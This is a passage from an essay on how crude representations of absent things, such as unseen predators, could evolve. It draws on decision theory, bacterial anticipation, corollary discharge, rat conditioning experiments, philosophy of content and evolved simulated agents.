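A vague representation may serve prey as well as a precise one. Suppose a stoat is hiding in one of eight equally likely places around a mouse, four to the left and four to the right. Knowing the exact place would take 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. There is a burrow on each side, and the mouse is safe if it runs to the side where the stoat isn't. It has only two possible responses, so it needs only the one bit that distinguishes left from right. The other two bits wouldn't make it any safer. Adding more burrows doesn't change this, since any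 burrow on the safe side will do.

A hunter needs more precision because it has to go where the other animal is. If a mouse is equally likely to come out of any of eight holes, a cat that picks one at random waits at the right hole 12.5% of the time. The cat needs three bits of information to be sure of the right hole, but one bit doubles its chances to 25% and two bits raise them to 50%.

A vague representation is harmless if the animal would respond to every predator in the same way. A mouse with one burrow should run to it from a stoat or an owl, so "something dangerous" is as useful to it as "stoat". The incubating tit, however, should leave the nest if the predator is a snake but stay if it is a crow. If snakes and crows are equally common and the two mistakes are equally bad, a bird that knows only that there is danger will be wrong half the time whatever it does, so it does no better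 than a bird that has noticed nothing and stays put.

Some animals may do best with a broad category. *Learning to distinguish between predators and non-predators* argues that prey that judge a predator by the smell of what it has been eating should benefit from generalising about which diets are risky when there are many kinds of predator. Broad categories may also have come first. Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, suggests that selection has partly differentiated specific defences, such as the subtypes of anxiety, from more general precursors.

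An unreliable representation can carry information even if it is usually wrong. Suppose that a mouse's stoat state is active on 60% of the occasions when there is a stoat and 30% of the occasions when there isn't. When the state is active, the odds that there is a stoat double. If they were 1:1000 beforehand, they are now 1:500, so the state is wrong about 500 times for every time it is right when it is active. Whether this information is useful depends on whether the mouse can do anything with it.

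### When is a weak cue worthless?

Imagine that the mouse has to make a single choice, to flee or to stay, and that being caught costs it 100 times as much as fleeing. For simplicity, assume that fleeing always works. The mouse should then flee whenever

probability of a stoat > cost of fleeing / cost of being caught = 1/100

which means whenever the odds are better than 1:99. At odds of 1:1000 it should stay. At 1:500 it should also stay, because the average cost of staying is 100/501, or about a fifth of a flight. The mouse does the same thing with or without the crude state, so the state is worth exactly nothing. The objector is right about this case, and it's a common kind of case, since most rustles are not stoats.

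But the mouse doesn't face the same choice every time. It is sometimes in long grass at dusk, where the odds are already 1:150, and doubling them takes it past the threshold. Suppose that on the occasions when the state becomes active, the prior odds are equally likely to be anywhere between 1:10,000 and 1:10 on a logarithmic scale. The share of occasions on which doubling the odds changes what the mouse should do is

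ln 2 / ln 1000 ≈ 0.10

or about one in ten. On those occasions, fleeing saves the mouse an average of 0.44 flights compared with staying. The state is therefore worth about 0.04 flights each time it becomes active. That's not much, but it isn't zero, and a state that multiplied the odds by three would be worth more.

The mouse may also have a cheaper response than running. Suppose that looking up costs a tenth as much as fleeing, and that it reduces the chance of being caught by three quarters. Looking up is then worthwhile if

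75 × probability of a stoat > 0.1

so the probability has to exceed 1 in 750. At odds of 1:1000 the mouse should keep eating, but at 1:500 it should look up. The same doubling that was worthless to a mouse that could only run or stay is now useful to it. This may be why so much of what tits do after an alarm call consists of looking at things.

If the mouse does have time to look, it no longer faces a one-off choice, because evidence accumulates until the odds reach a threshold. With evidence coming in at 10 nats a second, as in the earlier example, doubling the odds brings the decision forward by

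ln 2 / 10 ≈ 0.07 s

and a stoat running at 10 metres a second covers about 70 centimetres in that time. Raising the odds by only 10% saves about a hundredth of a second. There is no minimum strength that a cue has to reach before it saves any time, and each improvement saves a little more. This is the kind of gradual slope that Darwin needed. It also answers the worry that a vague inkling can't tell the mouse what to do, since the inkling only has to give a head start to the evidence that does.

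Selection could act on a head start of 0.07 seconds. In the invented example based on Lima and Dill's formulas, the risk of dying over a season was 35.1%. If a head start of 0.23 seconds adds ten percentage points to the chance of escape, 0.07 seconds might add three. The risk then falls to 33.7%, so the number of survivors rises by about 2%, provided that a cue precedes every encounter. Over many generations that is a large advantage. A single new mutation with a 2% advantage would still usually vanish by chance while it was rare. A standard approximation in population genetics gives it about a 4% chance of spreading, but a mutation that recurs has more than one chance.

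### False alarms

The other half of the objection is that acting on an unreliable representation would do more harm than good. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives the usual reply. If an animal loses 100 calories by fleeing from a noise and 10,000 if a lion attacks it, it does better to flee whenever there is more than a 1% chance that a lion made the noise. He concludes that 99% of the responses will be false alarms, and that these are normal, just as a good smoke detector goes off when someone burns toast.

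The 99% applies only to noises right at the threshold. A louder noise is more likely to be a lion, so the share of false alarms among all flights will be lower. At the threshold, the animal only breaks even, because a hundred flights use 10,000 calories and the one attack they prevent would have done harm equivalent to 10,000 calories. So under this principle an animal can be wrong 99 times in 100 without a net loss, but it must do better than this on average for the representation to be worth having.

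Zylberberg and DeWeese (2011), in *How should prey animals respond to uncertain threats?*, built a more complete model and tested it on an evolving population. At each step, a prey animal comes across an object that may or may not be a predator, and gives it a danger score. The scores of real predators vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Those of harmless objects vary in the same way around a lower number, ω, so the two overlap. The animal flees if the score is above its threshold, τ. Fleeing always works but reduces its chance of mating. The threshold that makes a lineage grow fastest is

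τ = ω/2 − (1/ω) ln{ Rmn(1 − α) / (α[mn(L − R) + L]) }

where α is the probability that the object is a real predator, L is the probability that a predator kills an animal that stays, m is the chance of mating, n is the number of offspring, and R is the proportion by which fleeing reduces mating.

In one simulation run, 15% of the objects were predators, and 80% of the animals that failed to flee from one died. Fleeing halved the chance of mating, and ω was −2. For these values, the formula gives a threshold of −1.645. The simulated animals weren't given the formula. They started with random thresholds and passed them on with small random changes. After many generations, the average threshold settled at −1.605, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Fifty more runs with randomly chosen settings also agreed well with the formula.

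At the threshold that selection produces in this model, the animals flee from 95% of predators and 36% of harmless objects. About two thirds of all flights are false alarms, because harmless objects are so common. Animals that fled from everything would live longest, but selection doesn't produce them because they would miss too many chances to mate.

We can also use the model to see what happens as the information gets worse. The closer ω is to 0, the more the two sets of scores overlap, and at 0 they are identical. Keeping the other settings the same and using the best threshold each time gives:

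| Gap between average scores | Flees from predators | Flees from harmless objects | Births minus deaths from predators, per 100 animals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no information) | 100% | 100% | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 4.005 |
| 1 | 96.3% | 78.5% | 4.28 |
| 2 | 95.0% | 36.1% | 5.55 |
| Perfect information | 100% | 0% | 7.40 |

This counts against crude representations. A gap of 2 adds 1.55 animals per step compared with no information, but a gap of 0.5 adds only 0.005. An animal with no information does best to flee from everything, and a weak cue hardly ever gives it enough reason to stay. The little success an animal has with such a cue comes almost entirely from what *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* calls bias, a general readiness to flee, rather than from discrimination, the ability to tell predators from other things.

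But the result depends heavily on how common predators are. If they make up about 4.6% of the objects instead of 15%, an animal with no information scores 4.00 whether it always flees or never flees. The same gap of 0.5 then raises its score to about 4.75, an improvement about 150 times as large as before. So a crude representation is most useful to an animal that would otherwise have no good reason to prefer one action to the other.

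A vague representation can also be very harmful. Suppose again that 15% of objects are predators, and that an animal with a gap of 0.5 flees only when a score is closer to the predators' average than to the harmless objects' average. This rule would be sensible if the scores were reliable. But because the animal mistakes 40% of predators for harmless objects and fails to flee, its own score falls to 1.1, far below the 4.00 it could have had by ignoring the scores and always fleeing.

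Extra information can't hurt an animal that makes the best use of it, but the first animals with a crude representation might not have used it well enough. Zylberberg and DeWeese's population suggests that selection can adjust a threshold to suit unreliable information, but those animals started with a wide range of thresholds. If a new representation arose in a population where every animal relied on it too much, selection might remove the representation before reducing that reliance. A representation that only weakly influenced behaviour from the start would be safer.

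The animals in Zylberberg and DeWeese's model are also assessing an object in front of them, not representing an absent one. The model can still apply to a memory because it doesn't depend on where the score comes from, but it doesn't include the fading of memories over time.

### When alarms are frequent or costly

The smoke detector principle assumes that each additional flight does the same harm. Suppose that a mouse has eight hours to forage each night, needs six to survive, and loses five minutes every time it flees. It can flee 24 times and still have six hours to forage, but fleeing once more may mean starving. That flight could be almost as harmful as being caught, rather than a hundredth as harmful. A mouse near this limit should flee only when a stoat is fairly likely to be there. If a representation only doubles the odds of a stoat being there, and those odds were low to begin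 with, they will rarely be high enough to justify fleeing.

Biologists have begun to build this into their models. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* first assumes fixed costs, then considers how fleeing should change as an animal's energy reserves run down. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of unimodal and multimodal predation risk assessment*, which covers birds, notes that responding too strongly can be the best policy under uncertainty, but that in other cases a full response may be relatively costly. Responding could be especially costly for reptiles, which may have to give up some of their limited basking time, according to *Response of leopard geckos (Eublepharis macularius) towards a multimodal cue*.

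The principle applies best when an animal wrongly expects danger, because it loses little by running from nothing. It doesn't apply when an animal wrongly expects safety, like Gärdenfors's monkey reaching for an imaginary branch. Hunting is somewhere in between. If a cat gains five times as much energy from a mouse as it uses in a pounce, and a pounce always succeeds when there is a mouse, it should pounce only when the probability of a mouse is above 1 in 5. At that threshold, four pounces in five would be mistakes, compared with 99 flights in 100 for Nesse's animal. Hunters also need more precision, so crude representations of predators were probably useful sooner than crude representations of prey. A cat can partly compensate for a crude representation by waiting instead of pouncing, if it loses little by waiting.

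### Expecting the wrong thing

A mouse that expects a stoat might be slower to notice an owl because its attention is limited. The change in probability doesn't explain the delay, since making a stoat slightly more likely hardly affects how likely an owl is.

Damselflies provide some evidence for this. In *Predator olfactory cues generate a foraging–predation trade-off through prey apprehension*, Siepielski, Fallon and Boersma (2016) exposed damselflies to the smell of fish, or to chemicals from other damselflies that had only seen a fish. The exposed damselflies became less active, as prey often do when a predator is near. They also missed a greater proportion of the prey they encountered, which is what we'd expect if watching for fish left them less attention for hunting. This is a drawback of being alert in general, so it doesn't show that an animal expecting one predator overlooks another.

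Still, we can work out when such an effect would matter. Suppose that when the mouse is in some crude state, the odds that a stoat is nearby are 1:500 instead of 1:1000, while the odds of an owl remain 1:100. Suppose also that watching for stoats makes the mouse 0.07 seconds quicker to recognise a stoat and 0.07 seconds slower to recognise an owl. If the two are equally dangerous, the mouse loses more than it gains, because an owl is still about five times as likely. Here, being specific makes an unreliable representation worse. A mouse that became more alert to everything wouldn't have this problem, although like the damselflies it might find less food. This is another reason to suspect that the first useful states were unspecific.

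The remaining danger is that an animal might mistake its own representation for something it perceives. In the earlier example, a rustle raised the odds of a stoat from 1:999 to about 1:99, and the mouse fled once the odds reached 1:20. If the mouse treated its expectation of a stoat as new evidence of one, it would count the rustle twice. The odds would rise by another factor of ten, to about 1:10, and the mouse would run without any further evidence. If the expectation kept reinforcing itself in this way, the mouse would flee at every rustle.

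A faint representation is less dangerous in this way than a vivid one. If evidence that doubles the odds of a stoat is counted twice, it only quadruples them, which is enough to cause a mistake only if the mouse was already close to fleeing. But even a weak state might build up if its own effects could set it off again, so it helps if the state fades quickly or can't trigger itself. A state that is triggered by a sound and lasts a few seconds is therefore a safer beginning than the ability to imagine a stoat at will.

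### When does a crude representation pay?

Whether a crude representation is worth having depends on how often it changes what the animal does, how much better or worse the animal does as a result, and what the state costs to maintain. It pays if

share of occasions on which it changes the act × average gain when it does > cost of maintaining it

where the average gain includes the harm from wrong changes. In the example with varying odds, the left-hand side came to about 0.04 flights each time the state became active. A state that used more energy than this would have been a burden, even though it carried information and the mouse used it correctly.

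The left-hand side will be largest where evidence about predators comes in slowly, as when they are well camouflaged, and where the animal would otherwise be undecided. It also helps if the animal can respond with little effort, such as by looking up or moving closer to a burrow. Vagueness about the predator's location does little harm if the animal has only a few places to run to, and vagueness about its kind does little harm if the same response works against every predator. The first useful representation might then have been a brief, general wariness after a sound, with a slight bias towards the side the sound came from.

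A crude representation is unlikely to help where the best action depends on details it doesn't contain, as it did for the incubating tit, and for Mugan and MacIver's planning prey when it couldn't see far. It also won't help an animal that already does the right thing without it, or one that can barely cope with the false alarms it already has. These conditions are fairly demanding, but they don't require the animal to have anything like a picture of a stoat. A tit that has just heard a snake alarm will approach a stick, which suggests that its representation of a snake is also crude.

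The burden of maintaining the state is the hardest part to estimate. Animals would probably never have evolved a memory, a way to set it and a way to respond to it just for the sake of 0.04 flights. But if most of that machinery already existed for some other purpose, the added burden could have been close to nothing.

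## What could the first representations of absent things have grown out of?

Several abilities found in living organisms could have supplied the parts for a crude representation of an absent thing. Bacteria prepare for conditions that haven't arrived yet, and earthworms ignore the touch sensations that their own crawling produces. Houseflies keep searching near the spot where they ate food. Rats can react to a sound as if they were tasting the sugar that usually follows it.

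None of these organisms is an ancestor of the others. They are evidence that each part exists and is useful by itself, but not that one part turned into the next.

### Preparing for what usually comes next

When a mammal swallows *E. coli*, the bacteria warm up at once and run short of oxygen later, as they move into the gut. They can live with or without oxygen, but they need different proteins for each and take time to make them. *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks* (Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie, 2008) tested whether the bacteria treat warmth as a sign that oxygen will soon run out. The researchers warmed *E. coli* from 25°C to 37°C while keeping oxygen plentiful. Genes for using oxygen became less active anyway, and some genes for coping without it became more active. Across the genome, the changes had a correlation of 0.39 with those that follow a real loss of oxygen,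 compared with −0.06 for ultraviolet light.

The cell's chemistry doesn't force the two responses to occur together. Tagkopoulos and colleagues grew bacteria in a reversed environment, where oxygen rose 40 minutes after each warming instead of falling. In fewer than 100 generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase increased by more than 50%. The correlation between the two responses, measured 16 minutes after warming, was 0.53 in the original bacteria and 0.19 in the evolved ones.

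It's less clear that the link is anticipation, because it also runs the other way. A loss of oxygen activates genes for coping with heat, even though the heat comes first in the gut. Tagkopoulos and colleagues suggest that *E. coli* also uses the two signs together to assess its present surroundings.

A cleaner case is *E. coli*, which encounters lactose early in the gut and maltose about three hours later. According to *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis*, lactose switches on the genes for digesting maltose, which spares the bacteria a delay when the maltose arrives. *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (Mitchell, Romano and colleagues, 2009) found that, in the links it studied in *E. coli* and yeast, early stimuli activate genes for later ones but not the reverse. Exposure to the first stimulus also made the microbes fitter when they met the second.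 When *E. coli* grew for months in lactose that was never followed by maltose, lactose stopped switching on the maltose genes.

Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*, tried to make bacteria evolve a new link between one substance and the response to another. They moved the bacteria back and forth every 12 hours between rhamnose, a sugar, and paraquat, a toxin. After 850 generations, bacteria that had just been in rhamnose grew faster in paraquat than bacteria that hadn't. This advantage was absent at 300 generations and present in two of the three alternating populations at 600. Bacteria that had evolved in only one of the two substances didn't show it. The growth results are not very secure, because there were only three populations per condition and some comparisons used a significance threshold as loose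 as p < 0.15. But rhamnose also partly activated a gene for resisting paraquat in all three alternating populations and in none of the others, which makes the link more likely to be real. The researchers don't know how the mutations produce it.

The working definition is broad enough to say that *E. coli* represents the missing oxygen, if switching genes on and off counts as behaviour, because the cell's state carries information about a shortage that hasn't begun. But that state concerns a general condition, with no object to track. Each link also connects one sign to one preparation, and only evolution can change it. An animal that expects a stoat needs predictions that it can update within its lifetime, often within a fraction of a second.

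### Cancelling what the animal causes itself

A more basic reason moving animals need fast predictions is that movement changes what they sense. An earthworm withdraws from a touch, but not from the same stimulation of its skin when it crawls (*Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*). Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, propose that much early sensing responded to the consequences of the animal's own actions. If so, animals have had to distinguish these consequences from outside events for about as long as they have had nervous systems.

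One solution is to send the senses a copy of each motor command, which biologists call an efference copy or corollary discharge. *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes how Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt tested this idea in 1950. Flies reflexively turn to follow a scene that moves around them, but they can also turn voluntarily without the reflex interfering. On von Holst and Mittelstaedt's account, the fly subtracts the motion that its own turn should cause:

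outside motion = motion seen − motion expected from the fly's own turn

Suppose a fly turns left, so the scene sweeps right at 100 degrees a second. The fly expects this motion, so the difference between the expected and actual motion is zero, and the reflex isn't triggered. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees, which reversed the motion it saw. The same turn now makes the scene sweep left at 100 degrees a second, and subtracting the expected rightward motion leaves 200 degrees a second to the left. The fly should turn further left to follow it, which increases the error. The flies did circle continuously once they started to turn. If moving merely switched the reflex off, rotating the head should have made no difference.

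Many copies of motor commands carry less information than this. *A primer on corollary discharges* explains that in nematodes and crickets they mainly filter sensations and inhibit reflexes. A cricket can deafen itself while it chirps with a well-timed signal, without predicting the sound. *Spinal corollary discharge modulates motion sensing during vertebrate locomotion* (Chagnaud, Banchi and colleagues, 2015) reports that in frog tadpoles, the spinal circuits for swimming also send rhythmic bursts to the organs that sense motion, so the signal follows the movement as it happens. A forward model, like the one that best explains how trout chase prey, also predicts the result of the movement.

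Selection could plausibly turn a crude muting signal into a forward model, because each improvement lets the animal detect more of what is happening around it while it moves. However, nobody has traced such a sequence in real animals. Even a good forward model normally predicts input that the senses are about to receive. To represent a hidden stoat, a prediction has to last when no such input arrives.

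### Signals that outlast their source

The easiest part to evolve may have been a signal that outlasts its cause, since no chemical signal stops instantly. *From foraging to autonoetic consciousness* (Hills and Butterfill, 2015) describes how bacteria depend on this. The molecules that a bacterium uses to track nutrients take seconds to return to their resting state, so the cell can compare current conditions with those a moment ago and change direction if they are getting worse. Houseflies turn more sharply after finding a drop of sugar, which keeps them nearby, and straighten their path as time passes without another drop. The nematode *C. elegans* makes more sharp turns in the first five minutes after researchers remove it from food than half an hour later.

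This behaviour is useful because food tends to occur in clumps. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a second drop lies near the first. If the fly searches half the nearby area and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 11%, by Bayes' theorem. If it searches 90% and still finds nothing, the chance is about 2%. A fly can approximate this calculation with a signal that starts strong and fades, without representing an area or a probability.

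The fading signal also helps explain how a memory could evolve when its parts are useless separately. If a sensory signal already triggers a response and happens to fade slowly, all the parts are present, and selection only has to adjust how long the signal lasts. In one of the simulated chemical networks that Tagkopoulos and colleagues evolved, a protein built up while a signal was present, and the cell converted it to its active form only after the signal had ended, just in time for food. Changing the properties of one other protein was enough to adjust the delay.

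In the same way, a mouse's alertness after a rustle could have begun as activity that took a few seconds to die down. This is a conjecture about mice, but slow decay and its usefulness in searching are well established. A lingering signal can only continue what the cue started, so if a rustle triggers no activity specific to stoats, slow decay won't add any.

### Cues that bring back a missing outcome

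Learning can connect a cue to something specific. A lingering signal makes this easier because the cue's trace is still active when the outcome arrives. But it is hard to tell what the animal has learned. Suppose a rat hears a tone before each meal and learns to approach the food cup when the tone sounds. It may have connected the tone directly to approaching, or the tone may activate a representation of the food, which then makes the rat approach.

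The psychologist Peter Holland spent much of his career separating these possibilities. The basic method is to change the value of the outcome while the signal is absent. Holland and Robert Rescorla (1975) taught rats that a signal preceded food, then made the food unattractive by spinning the rats rapidly after they ate it. When the signal came back without food, the rats responded to it less. A direct link between the signal and the response would have survived, because the signal was absent when the food was made unattractive. The rats must have combined the knowledge that the signal means food with the knowledge that the food is now bad.

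Rats also learned to respond to a second signal that preceded only the first signal, never the food. Making the food unattractive had little effect on their responses to this second signal. So the same species can learn with or without representing the food, and a learned response alone is not evidence of a representation.

In *Acquisition of representation-mediated conditioned food aversions* (1981), Holland tested whether the evoked state could stand in for the food during new learning. Rats learned that a tone preceded a particular food. They then heard the tone without the food and received a drug that made them ill. Afterwards they ate less of the food, although they had never been ill after eating it. The simplest explanation is that the tone evoked some representation of the food, which the rats associated with their illness. The food may instead have reminded them later of the tone,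 and the tone of being ill, but that explanation also requires a representation of something absent, in this case the tone.

The evoked state can be close to perception. In *Control of appetitive and aversive taste-reactivity responses* (Kerfoot, Agarwal and colleagues, 2007), rats learned that a tone preceded sugar in their mouths, and some later learned to associate sugar with illness. When the rats that had learned this second association heard the tone alone, they made the mouth movements rats make when something tastes disgusting. They had never reacted to the tone with disgust during training, so the response can't have been a weakened habit.

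Researchers could run a similar test on coal tits. They would first let the birds learn from harmless encounters, without any calls, that a certain snake is no threat, and then check whether the birds respond less to the call for it. If they do, the call must do more than trigger a response. No change would be harder to interpret, because learning that one snake is harmless might not change how a bird sees snakes in general.

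Holland later found that after a few pairings of a tone with food, the tone could stand in for the food when rats learned about illness. After many pairings it could not, even though rats still responded less to the tone once the food had become unattractive. It seems that what a cue evokes can lose its sensory detail with practice and still guide behaviour, because a hungry rat needs to represent only that there is food and that it is bad.

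These experiments are the best evidence that a simple cue can evoke a specific absent thing. But rats have large brains compared with early animals, and the experiments don't show how or when rats' ancestors acquired the ability.

### Running the parts without input or movement

A tone can evoke a representation of absent sugar in a rat, but the rat still has to hear the tone. To plan, an animal must also work out what would follow from an action it hasn't taken. Two theories explain how it could do this with mechanisms it already has.

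Germund Hesslow's *Conscious thought as simulation of behaviour and perception* (2002) assumes that the brain can begin an action without moving the body, that it can activate its sensory areas without outside input, and that an action begun without movement can, through association, evoke the sensations that would normally follow it. Those sensations can then prompt another action, and so on. On this theory, the animal doesn't need a separate model of the world. The mechanism that lets a tone evoke the taste of sugar could also let the animal's own motor command for a left turn evoke the view round the corner.

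In *The emulation theory of representation* (2004), Rick Grush argues that the brain contains models, which he calls emulators, of the body and its surroundings. During ordinary movement, an emulator receives copies of motor commands and predicts the results. Grush draws on a method that engineers use for tracking moving objects:

new estimate = prediction + K × (observation − prediction)

K, the weight given to the senses, ranges from 0 to 1. If the senses are reliable, K should be near 1, and the estimate depends mostly on the observation. In fog or after a delay, K should be lower. If K is 0, the estimate depends on prediction alone, and the emulator is running offline. On this view, imagining something differs from perceiving it only in how much weight the senses get.

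A gradual reduction in K seems a plausible way for evolution to get from control to imagination, but errors build up as K falls. If a trout misjudges by 10% the speed of prey moving at half a metre a second, its error is only 0.2 centimetres after the 42-millisecond delay in its vision, but 5 centimetres after a second without looking. Similarly, if each step of an imagined sequence has a 90% chance of being right, a six-step sequence has only a 53% chance of being right throughout. So a model good enough for control may be nearly useless for planning, and selection would have to improve it for that purpose.

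Both theories also require something to stop the imagined action from happening. Schilling, Rohlfing and Cruse (2012), in *Prediction as Internal Simulation*, stress that the body must be decoupled during planning. Their example is a six-legged walking robot with a simple internal model of its own body. The robot uses this model to help control its walking and can also use it to try out possible behaviours without carrying out a dangerous one. One model can therefore serve both purposes, but people designed the robot, so it doesn't show that evolution would produce the same arrangement.

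The blocking mechanism may first have served to delay actions that were already prepared, though as far as I know nobody has shown that it evolved for this purpose. A cat at a mouse-hole, for example, prepares to pounce and holds back until the mouse comes out. If preparing the pounce also evokes a representation of its usual results, the cat already has a very short simulation.

There is somewhat more evidence that animals reuse old mechanisms for thought. Rats sometimes pause at a junction in a maze and look back and forth before choosing. Hills and Butterfill report that brain areas associated with the outcomes of past choices at that junction are active during these pauses. They argue that searching through possibilities evolved from searching for food in space. In one experiment they describe, people who had searched a landscape where hidden resources were clumped together then searched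 sets of letters for words as if each set contained more words. The chemical messenger dopamine also helps regulate both kinds of search.

Hills and Butterfill call this evidence substantial but "not decisive", and I'd stress "not decisive". The experiment suggests that people have a shared way of deciding when to give up on one place and try another. It doesn't show which use came first, and dopamine is involved in too many other things to settle that.

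The microbes are even weaker evidence about ancestry. *E. coli*'s link between warmth and low oxygen seems to fit the guts of warm-blooded animals, so it is probably much younger than the first nervous systems. But the microbes do show that selection can produce and remove anticipation in organisms without brains, sometimes within a few hundred generations.

### Does a state this crude represent anything?

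A philosophical version of the objection is that crude states may have no definite content, and so may represent nothing. Calling them early representations would then assume what we are trying to explain.

The usual example of an ambiguous internal state is that of a frog catching flies. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving objects. A frog will snap at a fly or a suitable pellet, so its internal state could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". In a pond these nearly always go together, and the frog does the same thing whichever its state means. *E. coli*'s response to warmth is just as ambiguous, since it could mean "oxygen will soon run out", "this is a gut" or simply "change the way you get energy".

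Ruth Millikan argues that a state's content depends on what the rest of the animal needs from it. The frog's stomach benefits only when the state coincides with food, so the state means "food", and a frog that swallows a lead pellet has made a mistake. Karen Neander argues that the state means "small, dark and moving", because that is what the visual system responds to. If she is right, the frog saw the pellet correctly and was unlucky. Both answers are fairly definite, but they disagree, and a sceptic can take this as a sign that there is no fact about what the state means.

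Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) argues that the simplest representations describe and direct at the same time, which suggests that some of the ambiguity is harmless. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call means both "there's food here" and "come and eat". A chick doesn't need a neutral belief about food, a separate desire to eat, and a way of combining them. If the first state about an unseen predator was like this, its content was something like "danger, be careful", and it would be a mistake to treat it as only a description or only an instruction. We'd expect a crude state that had to be useful from the beginning to come with a response attached, as this one does.

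Dennett argues in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* that nothing has to settle whether a frog's internal state is about food or small dark things. He imagines moving some frogs to a zoo with no flies, where keepers launch food pellets past them. At first, a frog that snaps at a pellet seems to be mistaking it for a fly. After many generations of selection for catching pellets, the same internal state seems to be about pellets. The meaning doesn't change suddenly in any one generation, just as no single generation is the first of a new species.

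If content can change gradually, it can also become more definite gradually, as each new use of a state rules out some interpretations of it. Suppose a bird has an internal state that only makes it approach things that wind along the ground. "Winding thing" then describes the state's content about as well as "snake" does. If the state also makes the bird leave its nest cavity, "snake" fits better, because leaving protects the bird from snakes but not from winding sticks. The content narrows further if the bird stops responding after learning that a particular snake is harmless.

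I find this a convincing answer to the claim that crude states can't be the beginning of anything. The evolutionary argument needs a state that carries information and affects survival, and a state can do both while its exact meaning is unsettled. But the sceptic has a point about the simplest cases. Warmth changes the activity of *E. coli*'s genes because low oxygen usually follows, and it adds little to say that the bacterium represents low oxygen. It is more informative to say that a tone evokes the taste of sugar in a rat, because this leads us to expect disgust after the sugar has become associated with illness.

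Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, place internal models on a similar continuum. It runs from models that exist only implicitly, in an organism's body or its habits of action, to explicit models like Craik's, which can predict the results of actions. They argue that a model needs to be good enough to guide action, and that accuracy is secondary. A bacterium's model only has to support a choice between swimming straight on and tumbling in a new direction. The model in *C. elegans* largely sets which movement follows which, with a few points where either of two movements can come next. They think more complex organisms extended such mechanisms in stages, until some animals had models that could "detach" from the here and now.

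Pezzulo and Levin's paper is a perspective piece aimed partly at designers of artificial intelligence, and its sequence from bacteria to planning is an interpretation of other people's findings. Its broad use of "model" is also a drawback. If a bacterium has a model merely because it swims towards food successfully, then having a model is no evidence that an organism represents anything absent. They acknowledge that saying an organism has a model may just be a way of describing its behaviour, and that the stronger claim about how it works inside needs empirical testing.

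But they are surely right that simple models can be enough. Bacteria and nematodes are among the most successful organisms on Earth, and as far as we know they have never needed imagination. So a lineage with all the parts needed to represent an unseen predator might never have put them together unless it lived where doing so was useful.

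## Do simulated creatures evolve internal models?

Researchers can evolve simulated creatures from scratch and inspect every generation, whereas nobody can watch the tit's ancestors acquire a snake state. They start with random controllers, score each one on a task, copy the more successful ones with random changes, and repeat. If the score depends only on success at the task, an internal model can spread only by chance, by improving behaviour, or by accompanying another trait that does. Mugan and MacIver's simulated chases can't provide this kind of evidence because they compared designed controllers rather than evolved ones.

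### Catching small blocks and avoiding large ones

Marstaller and colleagues evolved agents in a world 20 cells wide and 20 high, with the left and right edges joined. The agent sits on the bottom row and can stay still or move one cell left or right at each step. Blocks fall towards it one at a time, moving one cell down and one cell sideways per step. The agent's task is to catch blocks two cells wide and avoid those four cells wide.

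The agent is six cells wide and has two upward-looking sensors at each end, with a blind spot of two cells in the middle. It cannot detect a small block directly over the blind spot. If only the two left-hand sensors are active, the block could be a small one right above them or a large one in any of three positions. The agent also cannot tell from a single reading which way the block is moving.

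An agent can work out a block's size and direction if it remembers earlier readings. Suppose it stays still while a block drifts over it from the left. Small and large blocks both activate the outermost left sensor first and then both left sensors, and this order shows that the block is moving right. At the next step, a small block has left the outermost sensor, while a large one still covers both. Marstaller and colleagues say the task can't be done without memory, though they don't give the data behind this.

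Each agent's controller had 16 units: four sensors, two motors and ten internal units. In one version, the controller was a neural network, whose units add up weighted inputs and squash the total into a fixed range. In the other, every unit was either on or off, and logic gates that each read up to four units determined the units' next states. Mutations could change the wiring as well as the network's weights or the gates' rules.

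Marstaller and colleagues tested every agent on all 80 combinations of starting position, size and direction. An agent that never moved would get 36 of them right. Each additional correct decision multiplied an agent's score for reproduction by 1.21, and nothing rewarded memory or prediction. After 10,000 generations, they traced the ancestry of the best agent back to the random controller it came from. They did this 200 times for each kind of controller.

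On average, success rose over the generations, and so did R, the information that the internal states carry about the world beyond what the sensors detect. The logic networks scored higher on both. Perfect agents evolved in 18 of the 200 logic-network runs, while the best neural networks made 77 correct decisions out of 80.

### Did the representations cause the success?

Two things that both increase over 10,000 generations will correlate whether or not one causes the other, so comparing the runs at the end is more informative. Among the 200 logic networks, those with higher R tended to be more successful, with a correlation of 0.55 between the two rankings. Among the neural networks, the correlation was −0.10, which is not significantly different from zero.

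Marstaller and colleagues suggest that neural networks find it harder to form memories because their units can only compute a squashed sum. But the way they measured R may also have hidden a relationship. The networks' internal units can take any value between −1 and 1, and before calculating R, they converted values below zero to 0 and all others to 1. A unit that settled at 0.2 after a small block and 0.9 after a large one would therefore seem to carry no information about size, because both values become 1. They argue that this conversion introduces no bias, but their argument applies to very fine divisions, not to a single cut at zero. Discarding detail from the internal states can lower R but never raise it, so the neural networks may have represented more than their scores suggest.

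In an earlier experiment, neural networks with fixed wiring became more successful as they evolved, while R stayed about the same. So some improvement is possible without more representation, perhaps through better reflexes.

Reflexes also seem to have improved first in the logic networks. Marstaller and colleagues measured how well an agent's sensor readings predicted its movement at the next step. On average, this rose early in evolution and then fell as internal states came to have more influence on the motors. We'd expect this pattern if selection first improved direct responses and then added memory to them. But as they point out, an agent that merely responded to older sensor readings would show the same fall, because those readings have to pass through internal units.

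### Is it representation or just memory?

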